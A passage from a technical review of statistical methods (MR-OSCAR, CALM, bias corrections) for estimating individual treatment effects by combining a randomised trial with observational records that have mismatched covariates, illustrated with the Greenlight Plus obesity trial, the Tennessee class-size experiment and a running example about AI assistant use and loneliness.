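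| s_δ log p / n | Learning the gap between logs and trial | More trial participants, or a simpler gap |
| s_μ log p_o / N | Learning the outcome models | More log users |
| s_g log p_z / N | Learning to impute V | More log users |

The bound for RACER, the trial-only estimator, has the same terms as MR-OSCAR's for Δ² and for learning how the effect varies, but replaces the other four with one for learning the outcome models from the n trial participants. When the log is very large, the last two terms of MR-OSCAR's bound almost disappear, so MR-OSCAR has the better bound if the gap between the sources is simple and V is easy to impute.

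The imputation term is often much larger than the error it bounds, although it looks like the main source of error because more data cannot remove it. The error it bounds is the difference between the outcome predicted at the imputed value and the average outcome over all the values V might have. For a linear outcome model, the two are equal if V̂ is the true average of V given the trial's covariates. Suppose V is 1 for 30% of people with a certain Z and 0 for the rest, and V = 1 adds 2 points to the outcome. Their average outcome is 0.6 points higher than it would be with V = 0, and inserting V̂ = 0.3 into the model also adds 0.6. The imputation then causes no error, although r²_im is 0.21.

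The part of V that Z cannot predict still adds noise to the outcomes, but it adds the same noise for RACER, which also lacks V. Comparing the two bounds therefore does not show which estimator is more accurate.

### Simulations

Pal and colleagues simulated trials of 300 people and observational data on 1,000, with 100 covariates. In the main design, 30 covariates were recorded only in the trial, 30 only in the observational data, and 40 in both. Outcomes were linear in a few of the covariates, and those recorded only in the observational data had the largest coefficients. The table compares the error of MR-OSCAR with that of RACER.

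| What the researchers varied | Error of MR-OSCAR compared with RACER |
|---|---|
| Coefficients of V, from 0.3 to 1.3 | Lower by 0.03 to 0.10, most clearly for coefficients of about 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Trial size, from 200 to 1,000 | Lower in small trials, practically equal in the largest |
| Share of covariates found in only one source | Lower with many log-only and few trial-only covariates, higher as the trial-only share grows |
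| R² of V given Z, from 0.1 to 0.9 | Slightly higher at 0.1 to 0.3, about equal at 0.4 to 0.6, lower above 0.6 |

The threshold of 0.6 is not a general rule. In the main design, every pair of covariates had a correlation of 0.4, so the 40 shared covariates explained 0.4² × 40 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 40), or 39%, of the variance of each log-only covariate, yet MR-OSCAR was already better than RACER. The two designs differ in how Z relates to V, which evidently matters as well as the total R².

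RACER would probably be the better method for a trial on loneliness. The best predictor of the outcome, loneliness at the start, is a trial-only covariate, and shared covariates such as age and amount of use are unlikely to explain 60% of the variation in what people talk about.

SR-OSCAR had the largest error of the three methods when the researchers varied the coefficients of V, the trial size or the predictability of V. It was therefore less accurate than using no observational data at all, even though it corrects its predictions with trial data in the same two stages as MR-OSCAR. When the logs are unhelpful, these corrections evidently do not guarantee that a method that borrows from them will be as accurate as using the trial alone.

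Pal and colleagues attribute SR-OSCAR's result to an irreducible error from leaving out V. But in this simulation, outcomes are linear and the covariates are normally distributed, so the average outcome given U and Z is also linear in U and Z. SR-OSCAR's correction can represent any such function. Its disadvantage must therefore come from the penalties and the limited data, and should disappear in a large enough trial.

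### The first Greenlight Plus analysis

The Greenlight Plus trial tested whether adding a digital programme (text messages, goal-setting tools and a caregiver dashboard) to ordinary counselling helps prevent childhood obesity. *A Digital Health Behavior Intervention to Prevent Childhood Obesity* (2024) describes the trial, which randomised children individually at six US medical centres. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, gives an average effect of −0.19 on the weight-for-length z-score, which measures how heavy a child is for their length, in standard deviations.

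Pal and colleagues analysed 860 children with complete data, 429 of whom had the programme. The health records they used covered 39,324 children outside the trial: 27,679 at Duke, 10,498 at Vanderbilt and 1,147 at the University of North Carolina. These children were again untreated, so their records could inform only the control arm.

| Block | Covariates |
|---|---|
| Z, shared | site, sex, race and ethnicity, language, weight-for-length at the start |
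| U, trial-only | birth weight, caregiver's education, household income, food security, health literacy |
| V, records-only | whether the child has insurance |

The researchers created the mismatch artificially. They had the insurance status of trial participants from billing records but ran MR-OSCAR and SR-OSCAR without it, so they could compare the results with ordinary R-OSCAR, which used the true insurance status in both sources. For MR-OSCAR, they fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the health records, predicted each trial participant's probability of having insurance, and used that probability in all the trial models. The table shows the 95% intervals for the effects on individual children.

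| Method | Insurance in the trial | Mean width | Change from RACER | Mean squared half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | no borrowing | 1.030 | | 0.283 |
| R-OSCAR | true value | 0.909 | −12% | 0.217 |
| SR-OSCAR | left out | 0.872 | −15% | 0.195 |
| MR-OSCAR | imputed | 0.831 | −19% | 0.178 |

MR-OSCAR narrowed the intervals most, but SR-OSCAR narrowed them about four fifths as much without using insurance. Even with MR-OSCAR, the average interval extended 0.42 on either side of the estimate, more than twice the size of the average effect.

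### Why the true covariate gave wider intervals

Using an imputed probability of insurance gives narrower intervals than using the true indicator, which seems odd. Pal and colleagues attribute this to how unevenly insurance is distributed. Few children in the trial were uninsured, especially at Duke and North Carolina. A regression that includes the true indicator estimates coefficients from these small groups, so the estimates are noisy. The imputed probability avoids this problem because it varies smoothly with the shared covariates.

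Part of the explanation may simply be that the two methods estimate different quantities. R-OSCAR with true insurance estimates the effect for, say, an uninsured girl at Duke with a given weight, whereas MR-OSCAR estimates the average effect over both insured and uninsured girls of this kind. The narrower group provides less data, so its interval should be wider even if both methods work perfectly.

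It is also unclear what the imputed value measured. About 58% of the children in the health records were in a category called "Unavailable/No Payer", which the researchers merged with the uninsured, so the model predicted whether a payer was on file. More than half of the children in the records therefore counted as uninsured, compared with a small fraction in the trial. Unless site, language and the other shared covariates explain this gap, the distribution of V given Z differed between the two sources, which violates the method's assumption. MR-OSCAR still had the narrowest intervals, so narrow intervals are little evidence that the imputation was good.

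### Why narrow intervals need not be accurate

The researchers computed the intervals in two stages. A lasso first selected the covariates for the final regression, and ordinary least squares then estimated their coefficients and standard errors. For a least-squares regression with k coefficients and n people, the squared half-width of the interval for a person's predicted value, averaged over those n people, is

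$$1.96^2 \cdot \frac{k\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

where σ² is the residual variance of the pseudo-outcomes. The intervals therefore become narrower if the noise σ² falls, which is what borrowing should achieve, but also if the lasso selects fewer covariates. Going from 20 coefficients to 13 would narrow the intervals by 19%, the same as the reduction from RACER to MR-OSCAR, with no reduction in noise. A method that starts from a log-based estimate of the effect may well leave the lasso with less to select.

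For noise to explain the whole difference, the residual variance would have to be 37% lower with MR-OSCAR, which seems too much. In the analysis by Asiaee and colleagues, health records reduced the prediction error by at most 28% at any site, and only in the control arm. Asiaee and Pal later analysed part of the trial with resampling-based intervals, whose mean width was 1.97 for MR-OSCAR and 1.98 for RACER.

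Intervals of this kind can also miss the true value far more often than they should, because they are calculated as if the analyst had chosen the covariates in advance. If the lasso drops a covariate that modifies the effect, the estimate is biased, and the standard error does not reflect this. Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald (2014), in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, give an example in which the coverage of nominal 95% intervals falls to about 56% in the worst case. The same intervals cover the best coefficient within the selected model at least 91% of the time, but that coefficient changes with the selection, so it is not the effect the trial was designed to estimate.

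Nobody knows the true effects for the children in Greenlight Plus, so the trial cannot show which method's intervals have the right coverage. A simulation could, but Pal and colleagues report only the error of the estimates from their simulations.

The paper lists weight-for-length at 24 months among the measurements associated with the size of the effect. The programme could have changed this measurement, so the estimates are hard to interpret if the models included it.

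### What imputation can add

An imputed value adds no new information about a person, because two trial participants with the same Z get the same V̂ whatever their actual V. A regression of the outcome on Z alone already averages over V. For example, if younger users have more emotional conversations, and such conversations are associated with loneliness, the coefficient on age will include that association.

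For ordinary least squares, the two approaches are not just similar but identical. Suppose the analyst fits both the outcome model and the imputation model to the same log users, without penalties:

$$Y = Z\hat\beta + V\hat\gamma + e, \qquad V = Z\hat\Lambda + w$$

The residuals e and w are uncorrelated with Z in the logs. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$Y = Z(\hat\beta + \hat\Lambda\hat\gamma) + (w\hat\gamma + e)$$

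The new residual is also uncorrelated with Z, so β̂ + Λ̂γ̂ is exactly the coefficient from a regression of Y on Z alone. MR-OSCAR's prediction for a participant is Zβ̂ + (ZΛ̂)γ̂, which equals SR-OSCAR's prediction. The two methods can differ only outside this case.

One such departure is regularisation, or any other restriction that makes the model with V simpler than the model without it. Suppose a single shared covariate Z, with variance 1, affects the outcome only through V. V has variance 1, half of which is explained by Z, and the outcome is V plus noise of variance 1. A direct regression of the outcome on Z estimates the slope with variance 1.5/N. An analyst who knows that Z works only through V can instead estimate the slope of V on Z and the slope of the outcome on V, then multiply them. The product has a variance of about 1/N, a third lower, because the analyst can estimate the link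 between V and the outcome more precisely than a regression on Z can.

A lasso can capture some of this gain when it sets the direct coefficients of Z to zero. But the gain is in the precision of estimates from the logs, which is already high when the logs are large. With 1,000 log users, the standard error of the slope falls from 0.039 to 0.032. With a million, it falls from 0.0012 to 0.0010. Estimating the same slope from one trial arm of 150 people would give a standard error of 0.10.

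This may explain why imputation helped in Pal and colleagues' simulations. Those simulations fitted outcome models with 70 covariates to only 1,000 observational records, about a third of them treated. In Asiaee and Pal's simulations with linear effects, which used 10,000 records, RACER, SR-OSCAR and MR-OSCAR differed by less than 0.001 on average. The designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

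Machine-learning researchers have studied the same question as learning with privileged information, meaning variables that are available when a model is trained but not when it is used. *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions from a baseline measurement when the training data also contain measurements taken between baseline and outcome. It proves that using these intermediate measurements makes learning more efficient if the series follows a linear system with normally distributed noise. This setting resembles the example above, since the baseline affects the outcome through the later measurements. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) finds little theoretical reason to expect an improvement in the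 general case.

The form of the model can also matter. Suppose loneliness rises with the square of V, and among people with a certain Z, V has mean 0 and variance 1. The average of V² is 1, but an analyst who imputes the mean of V and squares it gets 0. A regression of loneliness on Z alone would estimate the right average directly. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) shows that, for prediction in general, a sufficiently flexible regression can make the best possible predictions after almost any imputation, but the choice of imputation affects how hard that regression is to learn.

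Imputation helps more when V influences who gets the treatment in the logs. Suppose users choose between a voice and a text version of an assistant, and those who have emotional conversations prefer voice and were already lonelier. SR-OSCAR's model for voice users then averages over the topics of people who chose voice, which makes voice look worse. MR-OSCAR's model holds topics fixed and inserts their average among all users of the same age, which removes the confounding that topics cause, so its predictions need less correction from the trial. Neither test of the method covers this case, because treatment in the simulated observational data depended only on Z, and the Greenlight Plus records had no treated children.

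### Effects by a covariate that only the logs record

Companies may care most about how the effect depends on V, because they know what users talk about and could change how the assistant behaves in emotional conversations if those caused harm. But a trial that did not record V cannot show this dependence, even with unlimited participants and a perfect imputation model.

Suppose a trial compares voice with text, and its outcome lies between 0 and 1. Let V be 1 for people who mostly have emotional conversations and 0 for everyone else. V is 1 for 30% of older users and 70% of younger ones. In World A, the effect of voice is 1 for people with V = 1 and 0 for everyone else. In World B, the effect does not depend on V, and is 0.3 for all older users and 0.7 for all younger ones.

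| Age group | V | Share of the age group | Effect in World A | Effect in World B | Range allowed by the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | −1 to 1 |
| Older | 0 | 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.86 |
| Younger | 1 | 70% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.57 to 1 |
| Younger | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0.7 | 0 to 1 |

In both worlds, the average effect in the trial is 0.3 among older users and 0.7 among younger ones. The whole distribution of outcomes can match too, if 30% of older and 70% of younger users in World B have an effect of 1 for reasons unrelated to V. An analyst who imputes V assigns 0.3 to every older participant and 0.7 to every younger one, and a regression of the effect on the imputed value has a slope of 1. That slope is correct in World A, but in World B it would lead the analyst to wrongly attribute the difference between age groups to emotional conversations.

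The logs record V, but we cannot use them to tell World A from World B because they are confounded. Among older people in World B who choose voice, outcomes might be 0.7 higher for those with V = 1 and 0.3 lower for those with V = 0, for reasons other than voice. With similar confounding among younger users, the logs would look just like unconfounded logs from World A.

The ranges in the table come from Yamin, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation*. They use the fact that the effects by V have to average to the effect in the trial. If ν is the share of people with a given Z who have a given value of V, and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the effect for these people is between

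$$\frac{\tau(z) - (1-\nu)}{\nu} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\tau(z) + (1-\nu)}{\nu}$$

and also between −1 and 1. The limits correspond to the most extreme effects that the other people with the same Z could have. The ranges assume that V given Z has the same distribution in both sources and that people with the same Z and V have the same average effect in both. They become narrow only when Z almost determines V. If 95% of an age group has V = 1 and the average effect is 0.3, the effect for V = 1 is between 0.26 and 0.37. In that case, though, knowing V adds little to knowing the age group.

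Lenders in the United States face the same problem when they check their decisions for racial disparities. They are not allowed to record race for most loans other than mortgages, so analysts predict it from surname and address. Regulators used such predictions in an analysis that supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that two separate datasets, one with decisions and the other with race, are generally not enough to determine the disparity. As in the trial, many different answers fit the data equally well.

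This limits how far one can interpret the results, though it doesn't contradict MR-OSCAR's theory, which concerns effects by U and Z. Pal and colleagues conclude from Greenlight Plus that insurance is an important driver of how children respond. R-OSCAR could provide evidence for this because it used participants' true insurance status, but MR-OSCAR alone could not, since its insurance variable is only a combination of site, sex, race, language and weight.

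The ambiguity also matters when extending a trial's results to other users, which *Causal effect on a target population* (2021) studies. If 60% of older users on the platform had V = 1, instead of the 30% in the trial, their average effect would be 0.6 in World A but still 0.3 in World B. Imputing V in the trial would not show which figure is right.

An analyst can rule out some possibilities by assumption. If age affects the response to voice only through V, then World B is impossible, and the two trial averages determine both effects. If a is the effect when V = 1 and b is the effect when V = 0, then 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.3 and 0.7a + 0.3b = 0.7, so a = 1 and b = 0. Weaker assumptions may also help. *Partially Linear Models under Data Combination* (2022) shows that, when outcomes and covariates are recorded in separate datasets, restrictions on the shape of a relationship, or on how much of the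 outcome the covariates explain, can greatly narrow the range of possible answers and sometimes determine the sign of a coefficient. The paper also shows how to assess whether one such restriction is plausible, using a validation sample that records the outcome and all the covariates for the same people.

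## A second analysis of the obesity trial, with learned representations

MR-OSCAR imputes every log-only covariate (V), even those unrelated to the outcome. In the running example, V might consist of 200 variables describing what a user talks about, while loneliness depends only on how emotional the conversations are overall. The analyst then needs only one number per person. Asiaee and Pal use this idea in CALM (Calibrated ALignment under covariate Mismatch), which replaces imputation with encoders. An encoder is a function that condenses a person's covariates into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The logs and the trial need separate encoders because they record different covariates, but both encoders map people into the same space, so a model fitted to embeddings from the logs can make predictions for trial participants.

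### The steps of CALM

1. In the logs, the analyst trains an encoder for Z and V, together with an outcome model for each condition that predicts the outcome from the embedding. Training minimises the prediction error, so the encoder keeps what helps to predict the outcome.
2. The analyst freezes these models and trains a second encoder for the trial covariates, Z and U, together with a correction for each arm. Training minimises the error in predicting trial outcomes, plus a penalty on the corrections and another on misalignment between the two encoders.
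3. The analyst combines the corrected predictions into a baseline prediction and computes pseudo-outcomes, as in R-OSCAR.
4. The difference between the two corrected predictions is the preliminary estimate of the effect. A lasso regression on the original trial covariates then corrects it.

Misalignment is hard to measure because the trial did not record V. Asiaee and Pal therefore fit a penalised linear regression that predicts log embeddings from Z. They then penalise the distance between each participant's embedding and the one predicted from their Z. This is still a kind of imputation, but it imputes the embedding instead of V. Late in training, they lower the weight of this distance penalty to a fifth, which lets the encoder rely more on U. If people who live alone have more emotional conversations, the encoder can use that, whereas MR-OSCAR predicts V from Z alone.

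CALM-Lin uses linear encoders and CALM-NN uses neural networks, but both use a linear regression in step 4, so any curved relation between covariates and the effect in CALM-NN comes from the preliminary estimate. If the curve learned from the logs is wrong and the corrections in step 2 do not fix it, the linear regression cannot fix it either, however large the trial.

### When the error bound favours CALM

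Asiaee and Pal derive an upper bound on CALM's squared error. It is lower than the bound for MR-OSCAR when

$$\epsilon_{\text{suff}}^2 + (L_\mu + L_\delta)^2 r_\phi^2 + c_{\text{emb}} \;<\; L^2 r_{\text{im}}^2 + c_{\text{full}} + c_g$$

On CALM's side, ε²_suff measures the information about outcomes that the embeddings lose. The alignment error r²_φ is the average squared distance between a participant's embedding and the one the log encoder would have produced from their true V. On the other side, r²_im is the average squared error in imputing V. The c terms measure how hard it is to learn the outcome models from embeddings, to learn them from all log covariates, and to learn to impute V. The L terms convert errors in embeddings or covariates into errors in predicted outcomes.

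Suppose each of the 200 conversation variables has variance 1, and Z explains half of that variance. Then r²_im is 100. If a single summary with variance 1 is enough to predict loneliness, and Z explains half of its variance too, r²_φ can be as low as 0.5.

Much of this advantage exists only in the bound. MR-OSCAR multiplies errors in irrelevant covariates by coefficients close to zero, so these errors hardly affect its predictions. Asiaee and Pal prove that, with linear models and normally distributed covariates, the best linear encoder is equivalent to imputing V and then condensing it. Their bound for CALM-Lin therefore includes all the variance of V that Z doesn't explain, as MR-OSCAR's does. CALM-Lin's bound is lower only because models with fewer inputs are easier to learn.

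The bound is also very loose. Asiaee and Pal calculate that, for a typical simulation with 500 participants, the term for the confidence level alone could reach 1.73, whereas the actual squared error in their default simulation was about 1.06. One reason is that the final bound uses a constant in place of the complexity of the final regression. An intermediate step of the proof multiplies the error of the baseline prediction by this complexity, which shrinks as the trial grows, so the final bound overstates how much poor alignment increases the error in large trials.

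### Simulations with linear effects

Asiaee and Pal compared the methods in 51 simulated settings, with 20 repetitions of each. By default, the trial had 500 participants and the logs covered 10,000 people, with 30 covariates recorded in both datasets, 10 only in the trial and 20 only in the logs.

The comparison included two methods that do not calibrate to the trial, HTCE-T and HTCE-DR. Bica and van der Schaar (2022) developed them in *Transfer Learning on Heterogeneous Feature Spaces for Treatment Effects Estimation* to estimate effects in a small dataset using a larger one that has different covariates. HTCE-T predicts the outcome under each arm and takes the difference, and HTCE-DR regresses pseudo-outcomes on covariates. Both require that neither dataset has hidden confounding. Bica and van der Schaar leave for future work any guarantees that depend on how similar the two datasets are.

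In 29 settings, the effect was linear in the covariates. The table shows the root mean squared error of the subgroup effects in four of them.

| Method | V easy to predict from Z | Default | V hard to predict from Z | Quadratic outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline prediction | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| RACER, SR-OSCAR, MR-OSCAR, CALM-Lin | 0.76 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| CALM-NN | 0.88 | 1.18 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
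| HTCE-T | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.93 | 1.81 |
| HTCE-DR | 1.17 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.92 |

Four methods share the second row because Asiaee and Pal report differences of less than 0.001 between them. RACER, which uses no logs, had the lowest error in 11 of the 29 settings, more than any other method. In a separate benchmark that combined simulated outcomes with real covariates from an infant health study, the same four methods each had an error of about 0.205, compared with 0.23 for CALM-NN.

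Algebra explains why such different methods can agree so closely. In the linear versions, the log model's prediction for trial participants is always a linear function of their covariates X, whether the analyst leaves V out, imputes it or uses a linear embedding. Call this prediction Xb̂. If the analyst corrects it by ordinary least squares, the correction is X(β̂ − b̂), where β̂ comes from regressing the trial outcomes on X directly. The corrected prediction is then

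$$X\hat b + X(\hat\beta - \hat b) = X\hat\beta$$

which is the trial-only prediction. The preliminary effect estimate cancels in the same way in the final regression. Logs can therefore change the result only through the penalties, which matter little when the trial has enough people for its number of covariates. In the simulations by Asiaee and colleagues, where logs halved the error, the trial had 100 covariates instead of 40 and very little noise.

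With only 100 participants, the linear borrowing methods became unstable, and HTCE-T had the lowest error, 2.84. This was the only setting in which an uncalibrated method came first.

CALM-NN was much less robust when outcomes in the logs and the trial differed strongly. At ten times the default shift, its error was 2.25, compared with about 1.11 for CALM-Lin and the other linear calibrated methods, and 3.32 for HTCE-T. At this shift, borrowing from the logs with a neural network was worse than ignoring them. Asiaee and Pal suggest that the alignment penalty distorts the embedding when the two sources are far apart.

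### Simulations with nonlinear effects

In the other 22 settings, the effect was a curved function, usually a sine wave. The outcome depended mainly on V, and V shared five hidden factors with U, so the trial-only covariates contained a lot of information about V. CALM-NN had the lowest error in all 22, by margins of 0.09 to 4.53.

Asiaee and Pal attribute this to CALM-NN's ability to model nonlinear effects rather than to information about V that imputation misses. Its lead stayed between 0.45 and 0.59 when they made the outcome depend more on Z. Two other results support their explanation. CALM-NN had no advantage when outcomes were nonlinear but effects were linear. Its lead also shrank from 1.01 to 0.40 as U became more informative about V, whereas it should have grown if it came from using U to infer V.

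But modelling curves cannot be the whole explanation, because the error of the linear methods fell from 5.32 with 100 participants to 0.60 with 2,000. A linear function fits a curve equally badly at any trial size, so this misfit can account for an error of at most about 0.60. The rest of the 5.32 comes from having too little data. CALM-NN's error was only 0.79 with 100 participants, which Asiaee and Pal credit to the 10,000 log records it learns from.

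So CALM-NN probably learned much of the effect's shape from the logs. That works well in these simulations, whose description mentions no hidden confounder, but confounding could easily produce a curve in assistant logs. The comparison did not include a neural network trained only on the trial, which would have helped to separate the value of the logs from the value of a flexible model.

### Greenlight Plus again

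Asiaee and Pal also applied CALM to 330 children from Greenlight Plus and 8,867 health records. These totals match those for the three sites with records in the analysis by Asiaee and colleagues, so the children are probably the same. As in the first MR-OSCAR analysis, the researchers hid insurance status from the trial. They computed intervals for the effect on each child by resampling the data 200 times.

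| Method, from narrowest to widest | Change from RACER | Mean width of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| CALM-NN | −17.5% | 1.64 |
| MR-OSCAR | −0.7% | 1.97 |
| SR-OSCAR | −0.2% | 1.98 |
| CALM-Lin | none | 1.98 |
| RACER (trial only) | | 1.98 |
| No baseline prediction | +13% | 2.25 |
| HTCE-T | +76% | 3.49 |
| HTCE-DR | +108% | 4.12 |

Imputation narrowed the intervals by almost 20% in the first analysis but made practically no difference in this one. *B-CALM* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) reports a third analysis, which uses a Bayesian version of the method and gives yet another figure.

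| | Pal and colleagues | CALM | B-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the trial | 860 | 330 | 385 |
| Health records | 39,324 | 8,867 | 15,150 |
| Age at outcome | probably 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Insurance status | hidden from the trial | hidden from the trial | used in both sources |
| Quantity estimated | effect on each child | effect on each child | average effect |
| Intervals | 95%, least squares after a lasso | 95%, resampling | 90%, Bayesian |
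| Trial-only width | 1.03 | 1.98 | 0.34 |
| Change with records | −19% (MR-OSCAR) | −0.7% (MR-OSCAR), −17.5% (CALM-NN) | −9.4% |

The difference in trial size does not explain why imputation stopped helping, because borrowing should help more in a smaller trial, as it did in the simulations by Pal and colleagues. The smaller number of records is not a convincing reason either, since 8,867 is plenty for a model with about six covariates. Pal and colleagues suggest that imputation smooths a sparse insurance variable, but they offer this to explain why imputed insurance gave narrower intervals than true insurance. The CALM analysis also imputed insurance, yet gained nothing over the trial alone.

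The most likely explanation is how the researchers computed the intervals. Resampling can capture the uncertainty in the lasso's choice of covariates, which the least-squares intervals of the first analysis ignored. The algebra above also suggests that linear borrowing should matter even less with 860 children than with 330. This is a guess, though, because the papers do not compare the two kinds of interval on the same children. The age at which the researchers measured the outcome may also have contributed.

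It is also unclear why CALM-NN narrowed the intervals. V was a single yes-or-no variable, so the reason cannot be that CALM-NN condensed a complicated V. Better predictions may have reduced the noise, since Asiaee and Pal class Greenlight Plus among the cases where a nonlinear model predicts outcomes in the records clearly better than a linear one. However, intervals 17.5% narrower imply 32% less variance. If half the variance comes from the treated arm, which the records do not cover, and that half does not change, the variance from the control arm would have to fall by 64%. In the analysis by Asiaee and colleagues, records reduced the control arm's prediction error at these sites by only 5% to 28%.

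An encoder trained on the records could also improve predictions in the treated arm. But CALM-NN's estimates may simply vary less from one resample to the next. Resampling measures this variation, not how far the estimates are from the truth, so an estimator that always returned zero would have intervals of zero width.

B-CALM narrowed the interval by 9.4%, which is equivalent to adding about 22% more participants. This figure depends on an explicit assumption about how much children in the records may differ from trial controls with the same covariates. Assuming no difference would have narrowed the interval by 28.9%. In the B-CALM simulations, R-OSCAR, MR-OSCAR and CALM gave practically identical results, and their 90% intervals covered the true effects 89% of the time. Those simulations used no trained encoders, so they provide no evidence about CALM-NN's intervals.

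Yao, Cui and colleagues (2024) presented an earlier method for one-sided records like these in *Combining Incomplete Observational and Randomized Data for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. They call observational data "incomplete" when the treated or the untreated group is absent, not when covariates are missing. If the records cover only treated people, the method compares those people with trial participants to estimate the confounding bias, subtracts this bias from the recorded outcomes, and fits an effect model to both sources together. It assumes that people with the same covariates have the same average effect in both sources. The method could suit single-arm logs, but it does not solve covariate mismatch.

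### The class-size experiment again

To test against a known benchmark, Asiaee and Pal returned to the Tennessee class-size experiment. They again built a confounded observational sample by selecting pupils on their outcomes, and left out of the trial data whether pupils had received free lunches in kindergarten. The table shows the error for different fractions of the trial, averaged over 15 repetitions.

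| Fraction of trial used | RACER | SR-OSCAR | MR-OSCAR | CALM-Lin | CALM-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.12 | 51.20 | 51.36 | 51.42 | 50.61 |
| 50% | 31.33 | 31.40 | 31.65 | 31.33 | 31.53 |
| 75% | 25.87 | 25.97 | 25.89 | 25.90 | 26.04 |
| 100% | 23.60 | 23.74 | 23.54 | 23.60 | 22.30 |

CALM-NN's error was 3% lower than RACER's with a quarter of the trial data and 6% lower with all of it, but slightly higher in between. By comparison, using half the trial data instead of a quarter reduced RACER's error by 40%. CALM-NN's lead was largest with the full trial, where logs should matter least, so the lead may come more from its flexible model than from borrowing from the logs. The benchmark could also favour flexible models, because the "true" effects are estimates from a random forest fitted to the full first-grade cohort. The HTCE learners had errors of about 420 to 465.

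### Checking the alignment on held-out data

An analyst cannot compute the alignment error r²_φ directly, because it depends on the participants' unrecorded V. Asiaee and Pal approximate it with three quantities, calculated on people whose data did not train the encoders:

- the average squared distance between a trial embedding and the mean log embedding for people with the same Z
- the variance of log embeddings around that mean
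- the variance of trial embeddings around their own mean for the same Z

The paper proves that the alignment error is at most three times the sum. Across 102 simulated cases, the sum had a correlation of 0.995 with the true alignment error.

The proof assumes that V has the same distribution given Z in both sources, that U does not help predict V once Z is known, and that the analyst reweights log users if their Z is distributed differently. Under these assumptions, the deviation of a log embedding from its mean is unrelated to the trial embedding, so the cross term vanishes and the first two quantities add up to exactly the alignment error.

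The check cannot test the assumptions, because it does not use the participants' V. If people who join a loneliness trial have more emotional conversations than other users with the same Z, the alignment error changes but the three quantities do not. A good encoder can also do worse on the check. If living alone predicts emotional conversations, an encoder that uses this information moves participants away from the mean for their Z, which increases the first quantity even if the alignment has improved.

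Asiaee and Pal also recommend measuring how well the log models predict the outcomes of held-out log users and trial participants. An error well above the noise level shows that the embeddings are losing information or are misaligned. A small error does not rule out these problems, because the proof bounds the prediction error by the alignment error, not the other way round.

They suggest using CALM-Lin when the trial has fewer than about 200 people or the effects are plausibly close to linear, and CALM-NN when a nonlinear model clearly predicts outcomes better in large logs. Their simulations include exceptions to both rules. With 100 participants and curved effects, CALM-NN was far more accurate than CALM-Lin, and with quadratic outcomes but linear effects, CALM-Lin was better. In borderline cases, they also compare how well each version fits held-out pseudo-outcomes. This tests the effect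 estimates more directly than comparing outcome predictions does, but pseudo-outcomes are so noisy that a small trial may not show which version is better.

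## Borrowing the effect estimate itself, and what advertising trials show about its bias

The methods so far use logs mainly to predict outcomes, and even perfect predictions remove only part of a trial's noise. An analyst can instead estimate the effect directly from the logs, as the difference in outcomes between users and non-users with the same recorded covariates, and then correct the estimate for bias. This could add far more precision. With logs on a million people, half of them users, and an outcome with variance 1, the difference has a standard error of 0.002, compared with 0.063 in a trial of 1,000. But confounding usually biases the difference, and a small trial may be too imprecise to measure that bias. The logs must also cover both conditions. Most assistant logs contain only users, so in practice an analyst would compare two versions of an assistant, or heavy users with light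 ones.

### Learning a correction from the trial

In *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018) call the difference in the observational data ω(x) and define the correction as η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x). They estimate the correction in three steps.

1. The analyst estimates ω from the observational data with any method for subgroup effects.
2. For each trial participant, the analyst computes the pseudo-outcome with m = 0, subtracts the estimate of ω, and regresses the remainder on the covariates.
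3. The analyst adds the fitted correction to the estimate of ω:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \hat\omega(x) + \hat\theta^{\top}x$$

In their example, dutiful patients look after their health and also seek treatment more often than negligent ones. Treated patients would therefore do better even if the treatment had no effect, so the correction is negative. It would also be negative in the running example if lonely people are more likely to use assistants.

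Kallus and his co-authors prove that the estimate converges to the true effects if the correction is linear and the estimate of ω converges. Assuming a linear correction is weaker than assuming no confounding, since a correction of zero is also linear. The method can also estimate effects for people unlike anyone in the trial. In one simulation, the trial covered covariate values from −1 to 1 and the observational data covered −3 to 3. The effect was curved and the bias was linear, and the method recovered the effect reasonably well over the whole range. This required assuming that the bias followed the same line outside the trial's range, where there was no trial data to check it.

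How much the logs contribute depends on the form of the correction. Suppose there are two age groups of equal size. In the logs, users are lonelier than non-users by 0.50 among people under 26 and by 0.20 among older people. If the correction has a separate constant for each group, each constant is the trial's estimate for that group minus the logs' estimate. Adding it to the logs' estimate gives back the trial's estimate, so the logs contribute nothing.

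If the correction is a single constant and the trial's average effect is 0.10, the constant is 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25, and the corrected estimates are 0.25 and −0.05. The average comes entirely from the trial, and the 0.30 difference between the groups comes entirely from the logs. This difference has almost no sampling error, but it includes any difference in confounding between younger and older people.

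The logs also drop out of the result if the estimate of ω is linear in the covariates and the correction is an unpenalised linear regression. This complicates the results of a test by Kallus and colleagues, who applied their method to the Tennessee class-size data with the same artificial selection of pupils that Asiaee and colleagues later used. Kallus and colleagues tried one version with random forests and one with ridge regression, a penalised linear regression, and both were more accurate than methods fitted to either source alone. But the correction in their formula has no penalty, so if it includes a constant, the ridge version reduces to an ordinary regression on the trial, and its advantage is hard to attribute to the observational data.

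### Why the effect has to be the same in both sources

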